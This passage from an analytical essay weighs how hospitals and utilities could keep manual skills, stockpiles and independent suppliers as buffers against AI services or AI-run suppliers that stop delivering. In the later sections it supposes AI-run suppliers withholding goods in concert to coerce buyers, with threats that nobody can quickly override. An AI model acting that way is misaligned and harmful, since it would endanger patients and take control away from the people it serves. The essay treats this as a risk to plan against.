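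Planners can easily forget to settle who has the authority to act. At one American utility, power station staff may start their generators in a blackout if instructions are slow to arrive, but must wait for the control centre's instruction before connecting them to the grid, according to FERC (2017), a study by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. This lets staff begin the slow process of starting the generators even if the phones fail, and leaves the riskier decision to connect them to people who can see the whole grid.

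Someone also has to decide which cases are essential. One cancer centre in Straw and colleagues' review worked out its priorities during the attack, putting first the patients who were in growing pain or about to lose the function of an organ. A hospital can set such priorities in advance at almost no cost.

### How Ukraine restored power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened the circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Operators at one company saw their cursors moving by themselves. The attackers also wrecked the devices that carried commands to the substations, erased computers and flooded a call centre with fake calls for three hours.

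After a cyber attack cut power in Ukraine, the three affected companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to switch the substations by hand. They restored power within six hours. At one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, the attackers disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

Ukrainian crews could still operate the substations by hand because the Soviet-era manual controls were still in place and the crews "knew where to go", as Suzanne Spaulding of the US Department of Homeland Security said in an interview quoted by E&E News. The crews were also in practice, since ordinary equipment failures caused frequent blackouts. The attackers had also done little damage to the grid itself. If they had destroyed transformers, the crews could not have restored power by manual switching.

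Switching to manual operation took hours, but restoring remote control took much longer. More than two months later, the companies were still operating the substations by hand. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock, in 12-hour shifts, takes 100 people a day, and a total staff of about 200 if each works 42 hours a week. A company can manage with fewer by leaving the less important substations empty and inspecting them on a regular route.

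### Whether American utilities could do the same

The attack started a debate in the United States about how much manual control to keep. Three American security specialists had already argued in 2015 for putting more people and non-programmable controls back into the most important parts of the grid. One of them remembered a worker called Fred, who slept at the substation with his dog and changed settings when told to. Tom Fanning, then head of the utility Southern Company, pointed out that the industry used to run everything manually.

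Critics replied that spending on old equipment left less money for securing new equipment. A US official, Marty Edwards, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company in one small region than for one spread across several states. Another expert warned that adding analogue controls could be costly and might mean hiring people to run them, at a time when automation had made those skills less common (FCW, 2016).

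FERC's staff then asked eight utilities how they would restore the grid after a blackout without their remote control systems. All eight said they could do it, but more slowly and with many more people. Some utilities had lists of who would go to which substation. They would borrow staff from line maintenance and construction to read the meters, so that the people qualified to switch equipment could move on to the next site. In the control room, workers would track the state of the grid with coloured pins on paper diagrams. One utility had arranged for helicopters in case the roads were blocked.

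These answers are encouraging but probably give too optimistic a picture of the whole industry, because FERC had looked for competent utilities, including some with experience of blackouts and storms, and the utilities were describing what they would do. FERC recommended rehearsing a restoration without the control systems. One utility had already learned from such training that staff borrowed from other jobs needed regular refreshers.

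### What happens when hospitals lose their computers

Hospitals have had far more practice with manual procedures, mostly during unplanned disruptions. HFMA's *Hospital cyberattacks underscore growing financial and operational risks* describes recent incidents at AnMed in South Carolina and JPS Health in Texas in which staff had to follow downtime procedures and divert patients.

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. The best evidence on deaths during these attacks comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which linked a database of attacks to Medicare claims. It found that hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week of an attack, and that numbers recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%, according to the abstract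 in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

*Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier version by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, explains the design and covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared patients who were in hospital on the day of the attack with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that had not been attacked and subtracted the difference. The attack added about 8 deaths per 1,000 patients when the comparison was with other hospitals in the same state, a result that narrowly missed the usual test of statistical significance. It added 12 when the comparison was with hospitals that were attacked later.

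The earlier version found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, possibly because some very ill patients died in hospital instead of soon after going home. If so, the true harm would be smaller than the headline figure. However, the rise in hospital deaths was larger in the 31 most disruptive attacks, as one would expect if the attacks caused it.

The number of clinicians working in the hospitals hardly changed during the attacks, but they could do less. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%, and 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance. A hospital with enough staff may therefore still lack a working fallback if they can't see scans or patients' histories.

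Neighbouring hospitals took most of the patients who went elsewhere. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in San Diego, where an attack in May 2021 disrupted four hospitals for four weeks, seven times the 96 hours American hospitals have to plan for. The study compared 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments, whose own computers worked normally, in the four weeks before, during and after the attack.

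| Two neighbouring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Ambulance diversion, total hours a day (median) | 27 | 47 | 31 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The study had no comparison group, so something else happening in May 2021 may explain part of the change. But most of the measures moved back toward normal when the attacked hospitals recovered. Stroke patients at the neighbouring hospitals did not wait longer for a brain scan, even though there were twice as many of them.

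Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near one hit by a cyberattack, in which the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The study must have included few such patients, since one survivor among 22 would give 4.5%. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the 2017 attack. Dameff and colleagues point out that this study found no difference in deaths, but that the attack lasted less than 24 hours.

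Losing an AI service should do less damage than a ransomware attack if the hospital keeps its records, scans and phones. But the outage might last much longer, and none of these studies followed a hospital that worked on paper for a year. In every study, the staff had also been doing most of the clinical thinking themselves until the day of the attack.

### Which skills fade

Airline pilots have long worked with automation, and research on them suggests that the thinking skills needed for manual flying fade faster than skill at handling the aircraft. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually removed the automation. The pilots were a little rusty but mostly still good at reading the instruments and controlling the aircraft. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to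 do next, and noticing that an instrument had failed.

Pilots also get worse at flying by hand if they rarely do it. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann tested 126 pilots and reported in 2016 that those on long-haul routes, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than those on short routes. The study compared different groups, so it doesn't prove that lack of practice caused the difference. Still, recent practice seemed to matter more than time since training.

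If the same pattern holds in a hospital, a nurse who has relied on AI for five years would still be able to give an injection, but might be slower to notice that the prescribed dose made no sense.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on AI and experienced professionals comes from Poland. A standard measure of colonoscopy quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres that introduced an AI system to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The Decoder reports that 19 experienced doctors performed these 1,443 procedures.

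Doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than six points. A six-point fall would mean that doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than before.

Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and suggested that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI, but there are other explanations. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centres also became much busier, doing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas.

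Such a rapid loss of skill would also be odd, because the doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 procedures (47%) without the AI after it arrived. If skill declines in three months despite that much practice, a few hours a month will do little to preserve it. More likely, the doctors still had the skill but searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. That habit would probably wear off sooner than a real loss of skill, though the study didn't follow the doctors long enough to find out.

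*Relying on AI in Colonoscopies May Erode Clinicians' Skills* (2025) reports that detection with AI was not significantly higher than before its introduction.

### People who never learn the manual method

A service can also lose its manual workers because beginners stop learning the job. In a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, learned an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so the result went against its commercial interest.

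How people use the AI seems to matter a great deal. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils one of two AI tools, or neither, for practising mathematics. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without one. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those who had practised alone. In another 2025 experiment, people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who practised without one, even when they later wrote alone.

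These experiments lasted weeks at most and measured learning, not the gradual loss of existing skills. They are good evidence that AI doesn't have to make people less skilled. But a hospital that gives junior doctors an ordinary AI assistant may find in ten years that only its older staff can work without one.

### How many people a fallback takes

Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases a day with AI, and a trained worker can do 20 a day by hand. Replacing the AI completely takes 50 people. If only 30% of the cases are essential, 15 people can do them.

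If the service opens every day of the week and each person works five days, it needs 70 people to handle all cases and 21 to handle only the essential ones. If workers are out of practice and manage only 16 cases a day each, 15 of them do 240 and leave 60 essential cases undone, so the service would need 19 people on duty.

Suppose each person practises for four hours a month, at a cost of $50 an hour including overheads, and the service opens 250 days a year.

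| | Essential cases only | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| People on duty | 15 | 50 |
| Practice hours a year | 720 | 2,400 |
| Yearly cost of practice | $36,000 | $120,000 |
| Yearly cost of employing them only as a reserve | $1.5 million | $5 million |

Practising manual procedures costs little because the staff do other work in normal times, but employing enough of them is expensive. If AI has let the service cut its staff to ten, they can do 200 cases a day by hand, and the other five people needed for the essential cases have to come from somewhere else.

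The 700 cases a day that 15 people leave undone also pile up. After 20 working days, the backlog is 14,000. If the AI is then restored and can handle 1,200 cases a day, clearing the backlog takes another 70 working days. That delay is tolerable for routine check-ups. After a year without AI, the backlog would be 175,000, and many of the postponed cases would have become urgent.

For a long cut-off, the service therefore has to train more people, which is a reason to keep slightly more than the minimum number of trained staff. Suppose an experienced worker can teach two newcomers at a time, full-time, for three months. With exactly 15 trained people, nobody is free to teach. With 20, five can teach while 15 do the essential cases. After three months the service has 30 trained people, and ten of them can teach 20 more, so it reaches 50 after six months. Keeping those five extra people in practice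 costs $12,000 a year, and few things the service could buy for that money would shorten its recovery as much.

### Ways of keeping people in practice

The methods differ in cost and in how many real cases people handle without AI. These figures are for all 50 people in the example.

| Method | Yearly cost | Share of real cases done by hand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours a month of ordinary work without AI | $120,000, less the value of the work | 2.4% | May be too little |
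| Rotation, with five people always on manual work | $500,000, less the value of the work | 10% | Exposes many more cases to slower or poorer work |
| Two full days of drills a year | $40,000 | None, if the drill uses invented cases | Tests the plan but hardly keeps up speed |
| Outside reservists, trained ten days a year | $200,000 | None, if they train on invented cases | They may be unavailable, or unfamiliar with the site |

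Drills once or twice a year are enough to reveal problems such as outdated paper forms or a cupboard nobody has the key to, but staff need to do the work regularly to stay fast and accurate. Aviation uses both methods. Pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, and since 2013 the US aviation regulator has also encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable.

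Reservists are most useful if they used to do the job. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, retired employees who remembered the older methods came back to help. Tens of thousands of former doctors, nurses and other health workers offered to return to Britain's health service in 2020, but it put only a small fraction of them to work, partly because the checks and paperwork took so long. Reservists therefore need current licences, signed contracts and a login or key before the emergency. They also age, so the supply of reservists runs out if no younger people learn the manual method.

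The US Navy's return to celestial navigation shows how a lost skill can be recovered. Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant. The Navy stopped teaching it in 2006 because satellite navigation was far more accurate. It later worried that an enemy could jam the satellites or attack ships' computers, so it brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Naval Academy students in 2015. A skilled navigator can use this method to find a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour in fog.

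The Navy could quickly resume teaching celestial navigation because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and could help with the course. If every school had dropped the subject at the same time, the Navy would have had to start again from books. However, the new course for Naval Academy students was only about three hours long, which is enough to understand the method but not to become a reliable navigator.

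### When practice harms the people a service is for

If AI does a job better than people, every case that staff do by hand for practice is done worse. This applies to colonoscopy, because the Polish result on the benefits of AI is not typical. In COLO-DETECT, a British trial, AI raised the number of adenomas found, and doctors found at least one in 56.6% of patients with AI and 48.4% without it (The Hospitalist, 2025).

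The trade-off depends on how likely a cut-off is. Let s be the share of cases that people do by hand for practice, g the advantage of AI over a practised doctor, and N the number of cases a year. Let p be the yearly chance of a cut-off, f the loss of skill that practice prevents, and M the number of cases during the cut-off. Practice on real patients does more good than harm if

s × g × N < p × f × M.

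A unit that does 10,000 colonoscopies a year would do 2,500 during a 90-day cut-off. Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.2 points, as in the British trial, and practice without AI prevents the six-point fall in the Polish study. If doctors do 2.4% of procedures without AI, they miss adenomas in about 20 patients a year whom AI would have helped them identify. In a cut-off, their practice lets them identify 150 more patients, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off is above 13% a year. If doctors do 10% of procedures without AI, the number of patients missed rises to 82 a year, and the chance has to be above 55%.

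These thresholds are high, and they assume that the practice works, which the Polish figures give some reason to doubt. The calculation also counts all missed adenomas equally, although most never become cancer and doctors may find some at the next examination. As AI improves, practising on real patients becomes harder to justify, because g grows while f, the part of the loss that practice can prevent, stays about the same.

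So this is a good objection to switching off the AI for a tenth of patients, but a much weaker one to practice that leaves the AI running. A doctor can examine a section of the bowel unaided while the software records what it would have highlighted, then see its results and go back to anything missed. This takes a few extra minutes, but the patient still gets most of the benefit of the AI, and the doctor finds out at once what they overlooked. Similarly, a doctor can write a discharge letter and then have the AI check it. Staff can also practise on recorded cases with known outcomes, which puts no patient at risk.

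Those methods don't suit work where AI's main advantage is speed, such as directing ambulances on a busy night. For such work, it makes sense to practise when demand is low, with someone ready to switch the AI back on. Training on recorded cases also leaves out much of what makes a real shift hard, including the phone calls and missing information, so a hospital would still need an occasional drill with everything switched off.

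## How the buffers would hold against AI-run suppliers

The buffers that governments and firms have tried differ widely in how long they last and in who must act before users receive supplies.

| Case | How well it stores | Coverage time | Replacement time | Who controls release and refill | Result when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Decades for crude in salt caverns | 90 days of net imports under the IEA rule | Gulf exports still 26% below normal after eight months | Governments and obliged companies | Slow delivery, and diesel ran short |
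| American masks | Several years | Less than four days in 2020 | Nearly two years to rebuild the stock | Federal health department | Fast delivery, far too few masks |
| Artillery shells | Decades | Depends on the rate of fire | Over eight years at the March 2026 rate | US Army and its contractors | Old lines more than doubled output, a new plant made nothing usable |
| Pandemic vaccines | Impossible before the virus is known | None | Months, if the plant works | Health departments and private plants | Contamination stopped the Baltimore plant |
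| Rare-earth magnets | Well, but in many grades | Whatever each manufacturer holds | About three years for a new factory | VaultCo and its customers | Project Vault is untested |
| Chips | A few years for the newest types | Under five days for a typical American buyer in 2021 | Over four years for a new fab | Manufacturers | Toyota's larger stock postponed its cuts by months |
| Swiss medicines | Months or years, with rotation | Three months for antibiotics | Varies by drug | Government releases, companies refill | Hospitals had what they needed, by the government's own account |
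| AI services | Weights keep, answers don't | As long as local machines last | 19 days for Fable 5 | Whoever holds the weights and servers | Customers had other models, and no stored reserve has faced a long cut-off |
| Manual work | Skill fades without practice | Weeks, before the backlog becomes dangerous | Months to train more staff | The service itself | Ukrainian crews restored power in six hours, but deaths rose in American hospitals hit by ransomware |

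Most of the buffers that worked were already in ordinary use. Swiss companies sell their compulsory stocks to normal customers, the shell factories that raised output were already running, and the Ukrainian crews had regular practice with blackouts. Most failures happened because the next production step was missing, such as refining for crude oil or packaging for chips, or because nobody had refilled the stock since the last emergency.

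In almost every case, the replacement time was also much longer than the coverage time. That is tolerable after a flood, because the supplier is trying to recover. But a supplier that withholds on purpose can check how much is in the buffer before deciding when to act.

### When withholding pays

Suppose a supplier wants a concession from its customers, such as a higher price or a ten-year contract, and the concession is worth V to it. It loses r in revenue for every day it withholds, and the customers have enough stock for T days. Withholding pays if

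V > r × T.

If a supplier stands to gain $300 million (V) from withholding supplies and loses $5 million (r) for each day it does so, outlasting 30 days of cover would cost it $150 million, so withholding would be profitable. Outlasting 90 days would cost $450 million, which is more than it would gain. The break-even point is 60 days.

This test makes strong assumptions, above all that the buyers concede on the day their stock runs out and that the supplier needs the revenue. It also assumes that the supplier knows T, that nobody forces it to resume deliveries, and that it never recovers lost sales. The last assumption is often false, because buyers refill their stocks after a crisis. If they refill from the supplier that withheld deliveries, it recovers much of the lost revenue.

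| What the supplier really loses | Loss per day | Cover needed to make withholding unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| All its revenue, for good | $5 million | 60 days |
| Half its revenue, because buyers later refill half their stock from it | $2.5 million | 120 days |
| Only its profit, because it saves 60% of revenue in costs | $2 million | 150 days |
| A fifth of its revenue, because it sells the rest elsewhere | $1 million | 300 days |
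| Nothing it cares about | $0 | No amount is enough |

An AI-run supplier could easily be in one of the lower rows. If its main customers were other AI-run firms, as Kulveit and colleagues imagine, it could find other buyers for almost everything it withheld from people.

Buyers have little influence over what a supplier needs, but they can affect whether they have to concede to it. If their coverage time is at least as long as their replacement time, they can hold out without conceding until another source is working. This protects them even from a supplier with no interest in money. If coverage time is shorter, a stock helps only by making the wait expensive for the supplier.

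The test protects cheap but critical goods the least. A company that sells a hospital $2,000 worth of saline a day would lose only $180,000 in sales by withholding it for 90 days, while the hospital could lose millions. A bigger stock would hardly deter that company, so the hospital needs a second source.

### Stockpiles and a monopolist's price

A supplier with no competitors can also exploit its customers by charging more, without cutting them off. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977), in *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, asked whether a government could lower such a price by stockpiling. They treated an embargo as the extreme case, in which the import price is infinite.

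Their simplest model has two periods. In each, the seller sets a price p and consumers buy 100 − p units (100 is chosen for convenience). Production and storage cost nothing. Without a stockpile, the seller does best by charging 50 in both periods.

Suppose the government buys S extra units in the first period and releases them in the second. The seller can then sell only 100 − p − S units in the second period, so its best price falls to (100 − S) / 2. The seller anticipates this and charges slightly more in the first period. With interest at 5%, it charges 51.7 in the first period, the government stores 27.6 units, and the second-period price drops to 36.2.

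The government loses about 428 on its stock because it bought at 51.7 and sold at 36.2, which no private trader would do. But consumers gain more than the government loses, so the country gains 7.7% overall. The seller also gains 6%, because it sells far more in the first period. With twenty periods instead of two, the country's gain rises to 48.5%.

The result changes if the seller can bind itself to a threat. In one version, the seller commits to sell nothing in the second period unless the buyer purchases a large stock at a high first-period price, and promises free supply if the buyer complies. At the same interest rate, the first-period price rises to 65.6 and the buyer ends up about 57% worse off than if stockpiling had been impossible. When Nichols and Zeckhauser let the buyer make the binding commitment instead, the buyer takes all the gains.

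Human cartels struggle to carry out threats to withhold supply because their members want the revenue and their governments change. An AI-run supplier's threats might be more credible, for instance if buyers could inspect the rules it follows and nobody could quickly override them. This is speculative, but it suggests that buyers should want a person to have clear authority to overrule the system.

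Eaton and Eckstein (1984), in *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, found that the original result depended on the model's assumptions even without threats. When they changed how the seller valued income over time, or had the seller and the government act simultaneously, being able to stockpile made the buyer worse off. The seller expected the stockpile and raised its first price by more than the buyer later saved. They concluded that a government's purchases have to respond to the seller's price. A hospital required to buy 90 days' stock by a fixed date can't do this, so a monopolist could charge it more.

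Buyers also have a reason to leave stockpiling to others, because they benefit from each other's stocks. In the two-period model, two equal countries that act separately stockpile less than 60% of what they would if they acted as one. Countries outside a stockpiling alliance gain proportionately more than its members. This is another argument for compulsory stocks, like Switzerland's, over voluntary ones.

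### Reserves under threat of embargo

In the price model the buyer knows when it will use its stock, but buyers rarely know when an embargo will come. *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (Bergstrom, Loury and Persson, 1985) examines how to run a reserve under that threat. In a related model, from *Optimal stockpiling policies for resource-dependent economies* (Behrens, 1990), the best policy depends heavily on whether the country can borrow freely and on how it uses its workers and capital during the embargo.

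A simple example shows why uncertainty about an embargo's length matters. Suppose an embargo has a 1% chance of ending on any given day, so it lasts 100 days on average. A 90-day stock then has a 60% chance of lasting long enough. If the buyer cuts its use by a third from the start, the stock lasts 135 days and the chance rises to 74%. Even this buyer runs out about one time in four, so it should start looking for another source on the first day. In the model in *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources* (Bahel, 2011), the incentive to develop a substitute grows as the reserve runs down. But a hospital whose substitute takes months to set up would be making a mistake if it waited until its reserve was low.

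The reserve may affect the chance of an embargo. Ahn (2007), in *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve and Cartel Deterrence*, modelled a cartel that can cut its output and a United States that can respond by releasing oil, which lowers the price the cartel gets. If the reserve is large enough, a cut is never worthwhile for the cartel. But the reserve can sustain only a limited number of rounds of releases, which Ahn also calculated. Once it is empty, the cartel can restrict supply indefinitely, and if cutting output has no other cost, its best choice is to cut output by half.

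A single hospital can't deter a supplier this way, because releasing its own stock doesn't change what the supplier earns from other customers. A government reserve could, but only if the supplier cares about price. The emergency oil stocks of 1.85 billion barrels did not prevent the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, although no reserve is likely to have much influence on countries at war.

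A reserve can be useful even if no supplier ever withholds anything. Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi (1984), in *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources*, assume that a buyer's ability to survive an embargo affects the terms it gets in ordinary negotiations, and that nobody can enforce long-term delivery contracts across borders. Anyone buying from an AI-run company abroad would be in much the same position.

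### Several suppliers stopping together

A second supplier protects a buyer only if it keeps delivering when the first one stops. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 2% chance of stopping in a given year. If their reasons for stopping are unrelated, all three stop in the same year about once in 125,000 years. If half of each supplier's risk comes from an AI model that all three use, and any problem with the model that stops one stops them all, this happens about once in 100 years. That is 1,250 times as often, though the buyer's list of suppliers would look the same.

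Firms have good reasons to end up with the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

Using models from different companies gives limited protection, because their errors can be similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which complicates the result, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

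Better evidence comes from Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and measured how often each pair chose the same wrong answer, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum possible). They separately measured how similar each pair was by how much better a compression program did when it processed the two models' writing together. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors and the least similar 0.086. So choosing dissimilar models roughly halved shared errors beyond chance, but didn't eliminate them.

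Neither study measured withholding, and two models that give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question can still make different decisions about whether to supply a hospital. The findings give a reason to doubt that different brands are independent, but they show little else. A more direct test would take the models that suppliers use, present each with the same simulated offers, such as one from a hospital and a higher one from a data centre, and record which customers each model dropped.

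Suppliers could also stop together even if they use completely different models. A government order could cover all of them, as the American restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI nearly did in June 2026, or they could all accept the same high bid from another buyer. To guard against this, a buyer should keep at least one supplier managed and staffed by people. If a hospital with a $5 million annual drug budget buys a fifth of its drugs from such a supplier at a 10% premium, the extra cost is $100,000 a year.

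The money also maintains that supplier's skills. Arad and Hillman, in *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, analysed a country that can lower its future costs by producing an embargo-threatened good now, because its producers learn by doing. For minerals, CETEx's *Critical Stocks Critical Stakes* (2025) suggests that governments use purchase agreements to encourage new sources of supply while they build a stockpile.

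### Reserves that the supplier can reach

A hospital may own 60 days' worth of drugs but be unable to get them if an AI-run distributor stores them, because the distributor's software controls the warehouse doors and the lorries. If the distributor withholds supplies, the hospital can count only on the stock it could collect with its own staff and vehicles, using its own records of what is there.

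Each part of a buffer may also depend on a supplier that could withhold its goods or services. A standby server may need the vendor's permission to start, a generator may need a technician from its manufacturer, and an emergency fuel contract is useless if the fuel company is one of those withholding. A reserve that only the withholding supplier can refill protects the buyer once, and the supplier can see it running down.

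Fallbacks can also depend on each other. A hospital might plan to replace its AI service with a local model and its records software with a local server, but in a power cut both need electricity from the generator. If the diesel lasts four days, the local model has a coverage time of four days, even if it could otherwise run for years. Planners who assess each fallback separately will miss this dependence.

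Slow withdrawal is harder to notice than a sudden stop. Eaton and Eckstein pointed out that the American government had to answer a difficult question, what counted as an interruption, before it could decide when to release oil. Suppose a hospital may open its 90-day reserve only when deliveries fall below 80% of normal, and an AI-run supplier reduces them by 1% a month. The hospital could not open the reserve until the 23rd month. If managers had been filling the gaps from the reserve without declaring an emergency, they would have used 79% of the reserve by then.

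Prices can rise in the same way. An increase of 2% a month looks small on each invoice, but it adds up to 27% in a year and more than triples the price in five years. A supplier can also deliver drugs with less shelf life left, or answer urgent calls more slowly. Hospitals can catch most of this with triggers based on totals over a year, such as how much stock they have drawn, how far the price has moved from a rival's, and how old the goods are on arrival. Those triggers should start a search for a new source rather than a release of stock, which would only postpone the problem.

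Buyers can also make shortages worse. *Stockpiling and Shortages* (Klumpp and Su, 2024) studies the panic buying of toilet paper in 2020 and describes a loop in which people who expect a shortage stock up, which deepens the shortage and leads others to do the same. If hospitals all became worried about AI-run suppliers in the same week, they could empty the warehouses before any supplier withheld anything.

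### Why the suppliers might keep delivering

These precautions may prove unnecessary, since companies would presumably instruct their AI systems to keep customers who pay their bills. A larger stockpile can even benefit the seller, as in Nichols and Zeckhauser's model.

Competition is another safeguard. When OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, Anthropic offered more capacity within hours. If ten AI-run suppliers share a market and one withholds, the other nine can take its customers for good. Withholding works only if nearly all of them join in, and each has an incentive to keep selling. This argument is strong as long as the suppliers compete, have spare capacity and decide separately. Suppliers that run on the same model are less likely to decide separately, though the shared model could equally well lead them all to keep serving hospitals.

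The law also gives people considerable control. An AI-run company still has legal owners. Andon Labs, for example, is the legal employer in the shop that Luna manages. Owners can replace the system, courts can order deliveries, and governments can prioritize essential orders or take over a factory. But legal control of a factory doesn't provide people who can run it. If getting control takes 20 days and bringing in those people takes another 40, the replacement time is 60 days, and a buyer with 60 days' cover is safe. If nobody remembers how to run the plant without its AI, legal control achieves very little.

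A coordinated refusal by AI-run suppliers looks much less likely than a fault, a government order or gradual neglect of small customers. Much the same buffers help with all four, so a hospital can justify most of the spending without expecting a coordinated refusal.

### One hospital and five inputs

Suppose a hospital buys its medicines, power, records software, diagnostic AI and spare parts from AI-run suppliers, and all of them stop supplying it on the same morning. The figures below are illustrative and cover essential care only.

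| Input | Buffer in the emergency plan | Cover in the plan | Real cover | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Stock, mostly in the distributor's warehouse | 45 days | 7 days | 60 days |
| Power | Generators and diesel | 4 days | 4 days | 10 days |
| Records software | Paper charts | 14 days | None | 120 days |
| Diagnosis | Stored model on the hospital's own server | No fixed limit | None | 30 days |
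| Spare parts | Stock on site | 120 days | 120 days | 180 days |

Records and diagnosis fail immediately, although the plan expects power to fail first, after four days. Staff have blank paper charts, but the current drug doses and allergy lists exist only on the vendor's computers. The stored diagnostic model still works, but it can't receive scans without the vendor's records software. Doctors could still treat emergencies from memory and what patients tell them, as they did in several ransomware attacks, but they could not safely give most patients their usual drugs.

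The cheapest useful repair is a printable local copy of the essential records, updated every hour, which costs $60,000 a year. Connecting the scanners directly to the stored model adds $10,000 a year. If the hospital had instead spent $500,000 on extra medicines, it would still have been in trouble on the first morning.

After that, fixing one weakness exposes the next. The generators burn 1,700 gallons of diesel a day and the tanks hold 6,800, enough for four days. If the hospital closes some buildings and cuts its load by 40%, the fuel lasts 6.7 days. Reaching ten days at that reduced load takes another 3,400 gallons, which costs $27,200 at $8 a gallon, including tanks. The hospital can also move its medicines from the distributor's warehouse into its own store. If it then cuts use by a quarter from the first day, a 45-day stock lasts 60 days.

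| Repairs so far | Cost of the latest repair | What fails next | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Records and diagnosis | Immediately |
| Local records and scanner connection | $70,000 a year | Power | After 4 days |
| Lower load and more diesel | $27,200 once | Medicines | After 7 days |
| Own medicine store and lower use | $50,000 a year | Paper records | After 14 days |
| Basic records system on the hospital's own computers | $200,000 a year | Spare parts | After 120 days |
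| 60 more days of essential parts | $150,000 once | Nothing, if the replacement times are right | |

The ten-day replacement time is the least certain, because it assumes the government can quickly make a power company reconnect the hospital. If reconnection took 30 days, the hospital would need 20,400 more gallons of fuel, for about $163,000. It would also have to check that its generators can run for a month without a visit from the manufacturer.

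The basic records system is the most expensive repair, but without it the hospital could be forced to concede to the vendor. Suppose the vendor earns $4,000 a day from the hospital. With only paper charts, the hospital can hold out for 14 days. Withholding service for that long costs the vendor $56,000, so the vendor profits if it can extract more than that. If the hospital has its own system ready to take over by day 14, it doesn't have to concede. Before paying for any repairs, the hospital could spend a day with every outside connection switched off, which would reveal the missing drug charts and unreachable scans for little more than the cost of the staff's time.
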